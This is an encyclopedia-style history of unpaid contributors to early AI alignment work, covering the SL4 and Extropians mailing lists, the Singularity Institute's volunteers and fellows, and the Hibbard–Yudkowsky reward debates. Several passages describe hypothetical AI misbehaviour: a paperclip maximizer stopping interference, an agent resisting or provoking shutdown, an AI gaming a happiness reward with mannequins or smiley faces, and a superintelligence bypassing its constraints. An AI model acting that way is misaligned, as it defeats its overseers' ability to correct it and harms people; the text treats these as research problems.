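# Volunteer and hobbyist contributions to early AI alignment research

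## Who the unpaid contributors were and what they worked on

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursue what its makers, or humanity at large, intend. Companies and universities now employ people to work on it, but between the late 1990s and about 2018 a good deal of the thinking came from unpaid contributors. They argued on mailing lists and web forums, helped a small American non-profit called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and later entered a prize contest. Some were volunteers, who did research or support work for an organisation. Others were hobbyists, who did alignment research in their spare time.

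### The problem they took up

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) calls a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. In the usual example of how this can fail, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligent system with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Even without malice, it would have reason to turn the Earth into a paperclip factory and to stop anyone who interfered, since interference means fewer paperclips. A more precise goal doesn't obviously help. A system told to make one million paperclips and then shut down can never be quite certain of its count, so it has reason to keep recounting with whatever resources it can get.

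An off switch raises its own difficulties, which Nate Soares and colleagues later worked out and Burden and colleagues summarise. Suppose the system assigns a utility, a number, to being switched off. If the number is too low compared with its other options, the system will resist. If it is too high, the system has reason to behave badly enough that its overseers switch it off. If the designers set the number so that the system is indifferent, it has reason to gamble and force a shutdown whenever the gamble fails. A programmer who knows some probability and decision theory can work on a puzzle like this in the evenings without a laboratory, which partly explains why hobbyists could contribute.

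In the 2000s the goal was commonly called Friendly AI, a term coined by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the Singularity Institute's founders. He meant an AI that is generally benevolent and whose actions on the whole benefit humanity. This is narrower than alignment, because a machine that faithfully served a tyrant would be aligned with the tyrant without being Friendly. At first, the Institute aimed to build such an AI. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it stated in its tax filings up to 2006 that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The emphasis on preventing harm from other people's AI came later, though Burden and colleagues can't say exactly when.

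Unpaid contributors worked on technical questions, such as how a rational agent should make decisions and how a system that rewrites its own code could keep its original goals. They also worked on questions closer to philosophy or forecasting, such as whose values a powerful AI should follow and how suddenly it might arrive. Others edited a wiki or made introductory videos. Very little of the work involved running an AI system, because before about 2012 there were few systems whose behaviour was relevant to alignment.

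### Why there were hardly any jobs before 2014

In 1970 the statistician I. J. Good called for an association to consider the implications of machines more intelligent than people, and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980. Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director, quotes him in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a history posted under the name lukeprog. Thirty years after Good's call, Yudkowsky and two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Institute, which fitted Good's description.

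AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) puts the field's spending at only $1.75 million even in 2014, almost all of it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom directed at Oxford. About $0.95 million went on technical work, all at non-profits. Discussing his 2014 book *Superintelligence* in an article on the Oxford Martin School's website, Bostrom guessed that "about six people" in the world were working on how to control a superintelligent machine.

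Both figures depend on what is counted. AI Impacts counted organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligence, and left out computer scientists who studied verification or control for other reasons. Universities also supported the related subject of machine ethics, the study of how to make less powerful robots and software behave ethically. Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety* dates the emergence of machine ethics as a field to a symposium in 2005. People who wrote about machine ethics had little contact with those worrying about superintelligence. Budget totals also leave out unpaid contributors.

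The best evidence of why mainstream AI researchers stayed away comes from their own professional society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In 2008 its president convened a panel of leading researchers on the long-term future of AI. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported overall scepticism about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about any large-scale loss of control. The panel's subgroup on the question wanted scientists to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were. A young computer scientist reading this would not have expected a grant for work on superintelligence. However, the panelists saw value in research on understanding and verifying what complex systems might do, and some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion.

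About five years later, Selman, one of the panel's chairs, recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed alarmist. He thought a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machines had finally begun to see and hear. His account fits the 2009 report, in which Horvitz and Selman noted that AI scientists found the pace of progress somewhat disappointing. As long as the technology was disappointing, a company had no commercial reason to pay for research on controlling a far stronger version of it.

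Reputation mattered too. Bostrom told the same interviewer that a "crackpot factor" had long deterred academics. If he was right, amateurs continued to dominate the subject partly because their dominance kept professionals away.

Lack of money, and not just lack of interest, seems to have been much of the reason so few experts worked on alignment. In 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million for research grants through the Future of Life Institute, which was itself run by volunteers at the time. The institute received more than 300 applications, requesting nearly $100 million in total, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). Some applicants were probably relabelling work they already had in hand, but the number is still large for a subject that, as GiveWell also found, had received very little attention from people with real expertise in machine learning.

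### Kinds of unpaid contributor

Forum posters were probably the most numerous group. They could post without anyone's permission. They had jobs or other means of support and wrote about alignment when they had time. A well-known example is Wei Dai, a computer engineer who ran a mailing list for people interested in the idea that all possible universes exist. In *everything-list and the Singularity*, he told its members that he now spent most of his online discussion time at LessWrong, a public forum on rationality and AI, where he had written up his thoughts on decision theory.

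Organisational volunteers did sometimes menial tasks from someone else's list. In *New SI publications design*, Muehlhauser complained that the Institute's papers were "badly and inconsistently formatted" and asked for people who knew LaTeX, a typesetting system, to move them into a new template. Such requests went out by email a few times a month.

Visiting fellows were volunteers who lived at the Institute. The 2010 invitation, *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, offered stays of a week to three months, with the Institute paying for flights, room and board. Research associates were formally affiliated with the Institute but unpaid, though it might cover their travel to conferences. The scheme appealed to the Institute because it supported extra research "with almost no increase in our funding levels", according to a reply in the discussion of *The Singularity Institute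 is expanding its research program*.

Prize entrants were the last group to appear, after the AI Alignment Prize began in late 2017. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) had already listed large prizes for solving important problems among the things the Institute would do if its yearly fundraising grew by $500,000.

These roles overlapped, and people moved between them. Daniel Dewey, a research associate, did a volunteer's job by making the template for the Institute's papers, and he also left a post at Google to work with Bostrom at Oxford. Muehlhauser went from intern to executive director between April and November 2011. The line between paid and unpaid was also unclear. Staff of the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) asked the Institute about its finances and learned that some people on the fellows programme received $1,500 a month plus room and board, while others received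 only room and board. The Institute's full-time employees earned between $36,000 and about $80,000 a year.

The research had the same mixture of contributors. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* has six authors: Yudkowsky and Anna Salamon of the Institute, three visiting fellows (Carl Shulman, Steven Kaas and Tom McCabe), and Rolf Nelson, who is listed without an affiliation. The title page doesn't show who was paid for the work or who wrote which part.

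Students are hard to classify because an unpaid summer could double as a trial for a job. The Institute's *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns* offered a summer in the San Francisco Bay Area "with some possibility of staying on thereafter". People who lived on savings are also hard to classify, because they could work on alignment all week and "spare time" describes them badly.

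Other contributors were professional scientists writing outside their specialism. Bill Hibbard, who published *Super-Intelligent Machines* in 2002, worked on scientific visualisation at the University of Wisconsin. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to an online debate on the novelist Vernor Vinge's idea of a technological singularity, the point past which machine intelligence makes the future unpredictable. The list of invitees in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* includes Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, as well as Yudkowsky, who was still a teenager and had no formal education past high school. Several of the rest held university posts in other fields.

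A workable test is whether anyone paid the person specifically for alignment work. By that test Hibbard was a hobbyist, despite his distinguished day job. A fellow who received lodging and $1,500 a month falls somewhere between paid and unpaid.

### The organisations and venues

Most of the dates here come from Timelines; the first comes from Muehlhauser.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1991 | Extropians mailing list begins |
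| 11 March 1999 | Singularitarian mailing list begins |
| 6 February 2000 | First message on the SL4 mailing list |
| 27 July 2000 | Founding of the Singularity Institute |
| February 2009 | LessWrong opens |
| 30 January 2013 | Singularity Institute announces its new name, MIRI |
| 4 November 2014 | Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum opens |
| 10 July 2018 | Alignment Forum opens in beta |
| 29 October 2018 | Full launch of the Alignment Forum |

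Sources disagree about one entry in this short list, the date of the name change. Burden and colleagues put it in 2012. Timelines gives an exact day, taken from the announcement, and is more likely to be right.

### What survives, and how it misleads

Almost everything known about these contributors comes from their own writing in mailing list archives, forum posts and comments. The Institute also produced plans, progress reports and, from July 2012, a monthly newsletter. Enthusiasts later compiled timelines, largely from the same material.

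The earliest part of the record is the patchiest. Muehlhauser wrote that Extropians discussions from before 1998 were private by agreement among the subscribers, and that making them public would require permission from everyone involved. He uploaded what he could find from 1998 onwards, but Wei Dai found posts from 1996 and 1997 in the files and asked why. Muehlhauser replied that he had "probably got the year wrong". Nobody in the exchange could say when the private period ended, but either way several years of the list are missing. The surviving posts were hard to find until Dai put up a copy, because the site that held them blocked search engines.

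Other venues selected their members or topics. *LIST: Singularitarians*, which announced the Singularitarian list, invited people the organiser didn't know to send an intended first post or a reason for admitting them, and asked them not to take a refusal as an insult. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) reminded SL4 members that they were on a moderated "topic focus" list. Both archives therefore reflect the people and topics their organisers wanted. Some research never reached any archive. Yudkowsky and several collaborators worked on the theory of self-modifying AI between 2005 and 2007 but published almost none of it, partly because they feared helping others build dangerous systems.

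Organisations' own histories need checking against other sources. In the 2011 plan, the Singularity Institute described itself as a leader since 2000 in "studying the impact" of advanced AI, although for part of that time its stated purpose was to create one. Its list of achievements consists of publications, a conference and LessWrong. The plan doesn't mention Flare, a programming language that the Institute began developing in 2001 and dropped in 2003, or the theft of $118,803 by two former employees in 2009. The Institute did report the theft elsewhere, and Timelines covers both episodes. At FHI, by contrast, Sandberg (2024) warned readers of *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that his account would be neither unbiased nor complete.

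Pseudonyms are the biggest obstacle to counting contributors or identifying their occupations. Some are easy to identify, such as lukeprog, Muehlhauser's username. In a comment on the same 2012 post, ciphergoth mentions taking part in a 2011 workshop on the book that became Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the best-known work in the field, but gives neither a name nor an occupation. When Wei Dai doubted in the same thread that the history had been worth the effort, Muehlhauser replied that research and editing assistants had put in most of the hours. He doesn't name them in the post.

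## Mailing lists, 1996 to 2011

Before LessWrong opened, most public discussion of superintelligent machines took place on email lists, where subscribers who disagreed with a message quoted the lines they disputed and answered them one at a time. From the late 1990s, some of the subscribers to the Extropians list who were most interested in AI moved to smaller, stricter lists, partly because they were tired of the original one.

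### Who could join and what they could post

Extropians was the open list, and its subscribers discussed anything from new technologies to anarcho-capitalist ethics. Hanson complained that conversations about the singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. He invited 34 people to a debate in 1998. Thirteen of them wrote comments, Vinge replied, and for two weeks in September they continued the debate on Extropians with anyone who wanted to join. That month one subscriber used a free hosting service to create a separate list on superintelligence. Another responded, in *Singularity mailing list*, by recommending a list for people who wanted to prepare for the singularity and survive it.

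Yudkowsky tried to improve on the Extropians list by selecting who could join his Singularitarian list. In the charter he published with *LIST*, he made three complaints about Extropians: it had too little discussion of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. He would admit people with "time, brains, influence, or money". Because he expected money to be scarcer than brains, he would admit any millionaire who might be interested.

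When a member posted an essay, the list's rules allowed someone to respond and the author to answer, but the exchange then had to stop. Anyone who wanted to continue could go back to Extropians, or wait a week and write a counter-article of equal quality. Members were to treat messages as semi-confidential unless the sender had marked them public. Yudkowsky also ruled out discussion of ethics, philosophy and whether a given future was desirable in principle, because the list's purpose was to bring about the singularity as fast as possible. These rules prevented any proper argument about whose values a powerful AI should follow.

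The list opened after the date given in Timelines. On 5 April 1999, Yudkowsky announced that it would launch on 11 April. His charter gives the date as "Sunday, March 11th", which must be a mistake, because 11 March was a Thursday that year.

SL4 came ten months later and allowed longer arguments. The name means "shock level four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how much future technology a person could contemplate without alarm or blind enthusiasm. In Nanotechnology Now's summary, level one is virtual reality, level three is human-equivalent AI and level four is the singularity. The web directory Curlie quotes the list's four virtues of a post: "Intelligence, Fun, Importance, and Future Shock". A post needed only one of them. According to SL4's page about its chat room, the room was "sometimes newbie-friendly", unlike the mailing list.

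Yudkowsky moderated mailing lists by subject. When an Extropians subscriber described how quarrels had wrecked other lists, Yudkowsky wrote in *Re: comparisons with other lists* that he would immediately stop any discussion of racism or sexism on a list he ran. He thought these subjects mattered but that people could discuss them elsewhere. A few months later, he appealed to Extropians subscribers to speak up against "poisonous remarks" on that list. In *One humanity, all in the same boat*, he feared that many of the people who would have agreed with him had already unsubscribed.

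### How a message became a reference

List software gave every archived message its own web page, so people could link to an old argument instead of repeating it. In April 2001, for instance, Arctic Fox replied to a long message on Extropians by sending its writer, Adrian Tymes, to the SL4 archive (*Re: Making HAL Your Pal*, 2001). Tymes had been urging Yudkowsky to publish his technical notes so that others could find the gaps. As an example, he described posting a calculator for a plasma engine and only then noticing a flaw in it, though as far as he knew no other reader ever did.

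Others did build on some messages. Rolf Nelson proposed on SL4 that people might deter a hostile AI by making it doubt whether its observations were real. If a friendly AI would one day simulate hostile ones, a hostile AI could never be sure it wasn't in one of those simulations, and might hold back from destroying humanity. Readers found gaps in his version and turned it into a bargain between the two AIs, in which neither has to move first. People on LessWrong were still linking to Nelson's message years later.

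Yudkowsky mentioned the paperclip example on Extropians in March 2003, and by June 2004 SL4 members were treating it as familiar. Many readers took it to mean that people must choose an AI's goal carefully. According to the LessWrong entry *paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky has since said he meant a case in which the designers give the AI some other goal, but its internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary to a human. This reading calls for different research, because even a perfectly chosen goal wouldn't help if the AI settles on another.

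### Hibbard's critique of the Friendly AI guidelines

One SL4 argument is unusually easy to follow because Bill Hibbard, the Wisconsin visualisation scientist, kept indexed copies of the messages on his university web page. Hibbard was arguing with Yudkowsky, who had published the Institute's main technical document, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, in 2001.

Yudkowsky's AI reasoned from an explicit highest goal, revising its beliefs by Bayesian probability as evidence came in. Hibbard's used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to repeat whatever behaviour brings it reward, with human happiness as the reward. When they first clashed over these designs, in December 2002, Yudkowsky predicted that a system like Hibbard's would "short out" once it could modify itself. He argued that it would delete its reward mechanism, because leaving the mechanism running could only change its current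 goals, whatever they were. Hibbard (2002), in *Re: FAI and SSSM*, answered that Yudkowsky was imagining a crude learner. He argued that a capable one would need a simulation of the world to work out which of its past actions had led to a later reward, and that planning would develop from that simulation. This doesn't really meet the objection, since a system with a better simulation could also see more clearly how the reward mechanism was changing its goals.

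Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) made four objections, the first of them political. Yudkowsky had written that any regulations Congress produced would be unworkable, and that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were most likely to get safety right. Hibbard replied that the most powerful AIs would run on the $5 billion computers of wealthy organisations, and that these organisations, not the researchers, would choose the AIs' values. Companies would choose profit and governments military power, he argued, and only a strong public movement acting through elected governments could make them do otherwise.

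He also complained that the guidelines depended on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them. He objected that the definition of friendliness required the AI to analyse the minds of most of humanity, which only a superintelligence could do, and that until the AI reached that level, whoever built it could teach it anything. Finally, he thought Bayesian reasoning was an insufficient model of intelligence, because reasoning has to grow out of learning and sensory experience.

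Yudkowsky (2003) replied within a day in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He conceded the second and third points, calling his theory "confessedly incomplete" and saying that a finished one would have to specify how to teach the AI. He rejected the fourth and compared non-Bayesian reasoning to a perpetual motion machine, though Hibbard had only called Bayesian reasoning insufficient.

Yudkowsky thought Hibbard was worrying about the wrong political danger. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could give it fair ones, and that anyone who didn't would destroy the world by accident, so people competing to choose the values were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". This argument leaves out the person who knows how and chooses selfishly. Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that someone with such understanding would use it for anything so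 "small and mean", but that is a guess about character, and history supports Hibbard's refusal to rely on it.

Ben Goertzel, an AI developer on the list, thought the real disagreement was about speed. There would be time for peer review and regulation if AI improved gradually (a soft takeoff), but not if one system suddenly improved itself beyond human control (a hard takeoff). Hibbard accepted this diagnosis in a message of 26 May. He expected the first intelligent machines to be decades away, with years or decades more before the singularity, and he thought frightened voters would demand action in the meantime. AI has since developed in stages and in public view, and governments have begun to pass laws about it. This is closer to Hibbard's forecast, though the last stage could still be fast.

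Yudkowsky then asked for one specific, enforceable rule that would improve the odds, a challenge he said had defeated every previous advocate of regulation. Three days later, Hibbard posted a draft rule for any machine that learned and could perform more than about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. Such a machine's only initial reward would have to be human happiness. To enforce the rule, chips above a certain speed would stop working in large clusters unless they had an inspection certificate, or the government would restrict their sale to certified computing centres. Inspectors would work within design teams, and treaties would cover other countries. Hibbard admitted that he had no experience of regulation or law enforcement.

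His number is outdated, since a single AI chip can now exceed it in low-precision arithmetic. The reward was the weak part of the draft, but using computing power to decide which systems need scrutiny was sensible, and the European Union's AI Act later did something similar with the amount of computation used in training.

### The argument over human happiness

Under Hibbard's rule, experts on human behaviour would train an algorithm to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and the AI would receive reward when the algorithm detected it. Yudkowsky objected that a euphoric drug would satisfy this target, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He argued that while the AI was weak, it would earn the most reward by pleasing real people, so everyone would conclude that the design worked. The failure would appear only once the AI could replace those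 people with mannequins.

Hibbard answered on 30 May that Yudkowsky had described a simple stimulus-response device, which had nothing to do with intelligence. An intelligent mind, he argued, would build a model of the world in which human happiness went with family life, food, freedom and friends, and would act on that model. In his message of 11 May, he had already given the analogy of a baby who first loves its mother for warmth, milk and smiles, and as it learns, connects those simple values to a rich understanding of her. He now added that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice was a simple value of his own, yet he had never considered replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

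This conflates what a system knows with what it wants. An AI could understand that mannequins aren't happy people and still make them if its reward came from the shape of a smile. The baby does show that a learner can come to value more than its first rewards, but a human baby has a brain that evolution prepared for attachment. Durant Schoon, another list member, had raised this problem two weeks earlier in the same thread. He asked why the elaboration would happen at all, and wanted a design that would convince people it would go the right way and for the right reasons (Schoon 2003). Hibbard never supplied one in the exchange.

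The argument started again in June 2006, when, according to Hibbard's first response, Yudkowsky asked SL4 to check two draft chapters for a book Bostrom was editing. One chapter used a passage from a 2001 paper by Hibbard as an example of a fatal design that would lead an AI to fill the world with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard protested that he had abandoned hard-wired emotion recognition in a 2004 paper, and that it was contradictory to suppose an AI could rule the world but not tell a smiley face from a human.

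*Re: Two draft papers* (Hibbard, 2006) quotes Yudkowsky's reply at length. The reply was a much better argument than the mannequins. It distinguished between telling two things apart and putting them in the right category. Suppose an AI's training examples contain three human smiles, marked "plus", and a dozen dogs, cats, boats and cars, marked "minus". Later it meets smiley faces, galaxies and nanofactories. It can easily see that a smiley differs from a human smile. But a rule that puts both under "plus" fits the training examples just as well as the rule its makers had in mind, and the AI can't tell from the new pictures which rule is right. Extra intelligence doesn't solve this, because the missing information is about what the makers wanted.

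Hibbard revised his plan so that the AI would be rewarded for agreeing with people about what happiness is. He argued that humans clearly agree that a smiley isn't a person, and that a sufficiently intelligent learner would follow that consensus. Yudkowsky thought the revised plan had the same problem, since the AI might now build tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!".

Yudkowsky had the stronger argument about the particular proposals. His case was weaker for the broader claim that reinforcement learning was the wrong tool for "pretty much anything", and Hibbard was entitled to ask for a general argument instead of one example after another. Hibbard's prediction about classification has also held up fairly well. Current AI models easily distinguish a smiley from a happy person, although that doesn't show what a more powerful system would pursue. By 2006, Yudkowsky couldn't think offhand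 of a positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he would still call correct.

Little changed in practice. Yudkowsky kept the 2001 quotation because he thought it was clearer to outsiders than anything in the later paper, and he offered a footnote linking to Hibbard's rebuttal. Hibbard kept working on the problem and published further papers in 2012.

### Wei Dai's message on evolution

On December 31, 2003, Wei Dai sent the SL4 mailing list a short message titled '"friendly" humans?', which opens with the question "Why are we not faithful servants of our genes?" He reproduced the message many years later in *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment*.

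Dai argued that evolution had two ways of keeping people reproducing. It gave them built-in desires, and it favoured philosophies, learned in childhood, that told them to have children. Both were failing, because birth control let people satisfy the desires without having children, and since the printing press, rival ideas had spread faster than the old philosophies could adapt. He expected a superintelligence to escape human control in the same two ways. It would find it "trivial to bypass whatever hardwired desires or constraints" its makers gave it, and it might find their reasons for it to be friendly to humans silly.

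AI researchers now use the same comparison to explain inner misalignment, in which a trained system acquires goals other than those it was trained for. Evolution stands for the training process and humans for the trained system. Sexual desire reliably led to children in the environment where it evolved, but not once people had contraception. Dai had already made this argument in 2003, including the point that the mismatch emerges as the agent becomes more capable.

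Dai did not identify the mechanism, and his message never mentions training. He didn't suggest that a learning process might pick up the wrong goal because that goal earned just as much reward, or that a system might behave well during training to escape correction. He assumed that the AI's makers had given it its desires and that it then got around them, which is closer to reward hacking, where a system obtains its reward without doing what the reward was for. He focused mostly on how ideas spread, and saw cause for hope there because people might build only one superintelligence, or stop several from discussing philosophy with one another. Dai now thinks this last part has aged badly. His premise is also open to question. One commenter on the republished message pointed out that rodents, too, breed less at high population densities, though they have no philosophy.

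The message seems to have had no influence on the later research. Dai believes it went mostly unnoticed and that MIRI probably reinvented the idea around 2016. He had forgotten it himself, and thought the idea was new when he heard people at a MIRI workshop distinguish inner from outer alignment. The message's thread was one of 14 he started on SL4 between 2002 and 2008, according to *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*. In those years he also posted to Extropians and to his own everything-list, where some of the thinking behind his later decision theory first appeared.

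### What the format lost, and who saved the archives

The lists had no good way to record how far an argument had progressed. By late May 2003 the Hibbard discussion had split into so many threads that Hibbard gathered them into a single message, with answers to nine objections. Four days later he repeated his passage about babies and mothers almost word for word. Yudkowsky remarked that he had had similar conversations before. Schoon wrote that the question of when a project should start work on Friendliness had been "discussed exhaustively" and then went over it again. Looking back in 2011, one subscriber called the repetition the worst part of SL4 and suggested that somebody compile the list's best messages. He also complained of a lack of moderation, although the list had a moderator.

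Copying messages to several lists scattered the discussion further. Hibbard sent his June 2006 reply to SL4, a list on general AI and two transhumanist lists, so answers to it could end up in four different archives. His own index is useful for this reason, but it is a participant's account, in which he accuses the Institute's side of contempt for democracy and compares them to the Marxists he had debated in the 1960s and 1970s. Yudkowsky had given him some grounds for the charge of contempt on 29 May 2003, when he wrote that there was "no divine right of democracy" and that Congress couldn't understand how little it knew.

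SL4 faded after discussion moved to blogs. One participant had preferred to comment on Overcoming Bias, the blog that preceded LessWrong, because he expected that many of his readers would not bother to subscribe to a mailing list. In March 2011 a subscriber proposed that the owner close SL4 formally and preserve its messages. By his figures, LessWrong was about a thousand times as active as SL4. The response was mixed and muted. He left the list, as he had said he would, and reported that only spam had followed his last email.

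Preserving the archive was more urgent. It had already moved at least once, and the SL4 chat server shared a machine with the Extropy Institute and several other organisations. The subscriber pointed out that keeping the links working would cost at least $8 a year for the domain name alone, and he doubted that the site would last beyond 2030. Somebody copied the web pages that May and put them online for download. Dai wanted the original mailbox file, which he could have loaded into Google Groups, but his own copy went back only to 2002. He had asked Yudkowsky for the file some years before and received no answer.

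Dai now hosts a copy of the SL4 web pages, as he does for Extropians. The pages differ slightly from what subscribers first saw. In a message from December 2002, the links to the Institute's documents go to the web address it adopted under the name MIRI, so someone must have updated them when regenerating the archive in July 2013. Hibbard's copies of the 2003 messages still have the old addresses.

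## Volunteers and visiting fellows at the Singularity Institute

Some of the SL4 subscribers who argued about Friendly AI also did unpaid work for the Singularity Institute, which had very few staff. At first they worked from home and met online. The Institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005, and from 2009 it invited volunteers to live and work in a shared house there. By then it had to persuade people that they didn't need to be geniuses to apply.

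### Working from home, 2001 to 2004

One of the earliest volunteer projects was Flare, a programming language that the Institute launched in July 2001 under the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin and later dropped. In his *flare announcement*, Myshkin looked forward to working with the "programmers and volunteers" who would build it as an open-source project. KurzweilAI's *XML-based ‘Flare’ programming language project launched* (2001) quotes Yudkowsky's reason for wanting Flare. He thought existing tools were inadequate for AI, and that a language that its own programs could easily modify would let an AI examine and rework its source code.

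The Singularity Institute (2001) contrasted Flare, its planned programming language, with Lisp, which had long been popular with AI researchers. Programs and data are both lists in Lisp, whereas in Flare both would be XML, a format made of nested, labelled elements. Anyone can add a new element inside an existing one without breaking what is already there, and the Institute expected this to make programs easier to adapt.

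Institute staff later told GiveWell that Flare could have "taken off", but that Yudkowsky had decided it was the wrong problem to solve. By 2009 he was telling readers in the comments on *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* that "AI is not a coding problem". If he was right, volunteer programmers had little to contribute to the Institute's main project.

According to Timelines, the Institute appointed Christian Rovner as volunteer coordinator in September 2002 and announced a mailing list for volunteers a month later. In the Institute's first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), the new executive director, Tyler Emerson, thanked nine volunteers by name and singled out Rovner for making "tangible progress each week for eight weeks", which suggests that most volunteers worked less regularly. The volunteers met in a chat room every Sunday evening to plan. One volunteer, Michael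 Anissimov, had been volunteering for two years when the Institute made him its advocacy director in April 2004.

The Institute could hardly have paid for this help. For March and April 2004, Emerson listed two large donations totalling $8,200, two of $200, and five donors who together gave $280 a month. He was also looking for people to match up to $10,000 in donations towards a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky.

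Emerson's most urgent request was for help with 3 Laws Unsafe, a website timed for the 16 July release of the film *I, Robot*. The film took its title from a book of stories by Isaac Asimov, whose robots must not harm people, must obey orders and must protect themselves, in that order of priority. Asimov often wrote about how these laws failed, but the Institute thought many people took them seriously as a way of keeping real AI safe. It wanted designers, writers, and promoters who could get the site ranked highly in searches related to the film.

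The site was ready with a day to spare, and Emerson publicised it in *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign* (2004). On the day of the film's release, Emerson (2004) had a notice on the blog Boing Boing. The technology site Slashdot opened *I, Robot Hits the Theaters* with nearly the same wording, above a reader's review of the film. The item drew 639 comments, many presumably about the film. A small website with a fixed deadline suited scattered volunteers much better than a new programming language did.

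### The seed AI programmer essay

The Institute was far more selective about who could work on the AI itself. It planned to build a "seed AI", which would improve itself, and by May 2004 its development team had two confirmed members, including Yudkowsky. Emerson wrote that volunteers who "make the grade" might be able to start immediately. He referred them to Yudkowsky's essay "So You Want to Be a Seed AI Programmer" (about 2002) on the SL4 wiki.

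One reader recalled in 2009 that the essay explained for several pages that the best programmers on the planet might not be good enough, then added that the project would probably use Java, an ordinary commercial language. Another remembered that everyone else could donate or try for one of a limited number of places for programmers who weren't geniuses.

Yudkowsky did turn people away. In *Above-Average AI Scientists*, he recalls having trouble explaining to an eager man that the man "didn't have a hope" of working on Friendly AI. The man answered that if someone with a master's degree in chemistry wasn't intelligent enough, Yudkowsky would struggle to find anyone. Yudkowsky's point was that people can't easily distinguish the levels of ability above their own. If so, this is a problem for the essay, because Emerson asked readers to decide whether they might be suitable before getting in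 touch, and someone who was good enough might have had no way of knowing it.

By 2005 people who hoped to build general AI had their own mailing list, seedaiwannabees, where they disagreed about how many people it would take. Michael Wilson thought the first general AI might well be the work of "one mad genius", perhaps with a team to carry out instructions. He had tried to design one with other people and found that collaborating didn't work. Justin Corwin (2005), in *Introduction TRANSPLANTED from seedaiwannabees*, replied that even Google, supposedly a simple idea of two graduate students, depended on a file system and computer clusters that its founders hadn't designed. He also thought that anyone working alone would get stuck or make conceptual mistakes. A very high bar makes sense on Wilson's view, but on Corwin's it meant the Institute was discouraging people it would need.

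In April 2003, Yudkowsky told SL4 that the Institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he also hoped to attract them by writing a book on rationality. The book apparently became the long series of blog posts he used to start LessWrong. Many of the Institute's visiting fellows discovered it through that forum, but some LessWrong readers had also read the essay and concluded that the Institute didn't want them.

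Several readers said in December 2009, under the call for visiting fellows, that the essay had discouraged them. One said it had sounded like "only the cool kids can play with us". Another wrote that almost everyone he had discussed it with outside the Institute had got the same wrong impression. A third had long been discouraged by it but had applied that day. These were only a handful of people who still read the Institute's announcements, and anyone the essay had put off for good was unlikely to be among them.

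Yudkowsky replied that the essay applied only to people who wanted to be on the "Final Programming Team of the End of the World", and that it needed updating. He hadn't looked at it in a long while. He also said that Anna Salamon, who had written the call, could cooperate with a much wider range of people than he could.

### Salamon's invitations

The Institute had taken on interns before. In 2008, Google's Summer of Code programme funded 11 of them to work on OpenCog, an open-source AI project directed by Ben Goertzel, the Institute's director of research. Those interns were helping to build an AI, whereas Salamon wanted people who would mostly study AI's risks, write about them and explain them to others.

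In the spring of 2009, she made a tentative first call, *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns*, explaining that the Institute was still finding out who was available and thinking about what they might do. One reader replied that a first attempt at volunteering for Yudkowsky had "ended badly", for outside and personal reasons, and that the Institute's short-term goals had been hard to understand or agree with. The reader thought the Institute had produced nothing useful since Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better.

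By December Salamon had run one summer programme and was much more direct. In *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (Salamon, 2009), she wrote that more than one brilliant person had failed to get in touch for fear of not being good enough. "That kind of timidity destroys the world, by failing to save it", she wrote, and asked readers to let the Institute be the one to say no. The Institute would lose far more by missing a capable applicant than by reading an extra application.

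In the 2010 call, *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, Salamon told readers not to be intimidated, and in the same sentence said that the Institute contained most of the smartest people she had ever met. The only requirements were being capable, seriously aspiring to rationality and caring about reducing existential risk. "Dazzling brilliance at math or philosophy" was a bonus, as were legal training, management experience, web design, extraversion and any way an applicant differed from the typical LessWrong reader.

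The calls brought in applications. Soon after the December post, Salamon said that 19 people had emailed. In 2010 readers announced "email sent" in the comments, and others voted these comments up, partly to encourage anyone who was hesitating. However, replies depended on one busy person. Salamon found one message in her spam folder, and an applicant who had written on 10 January was still waiting for a reply when he asked about it publicly.

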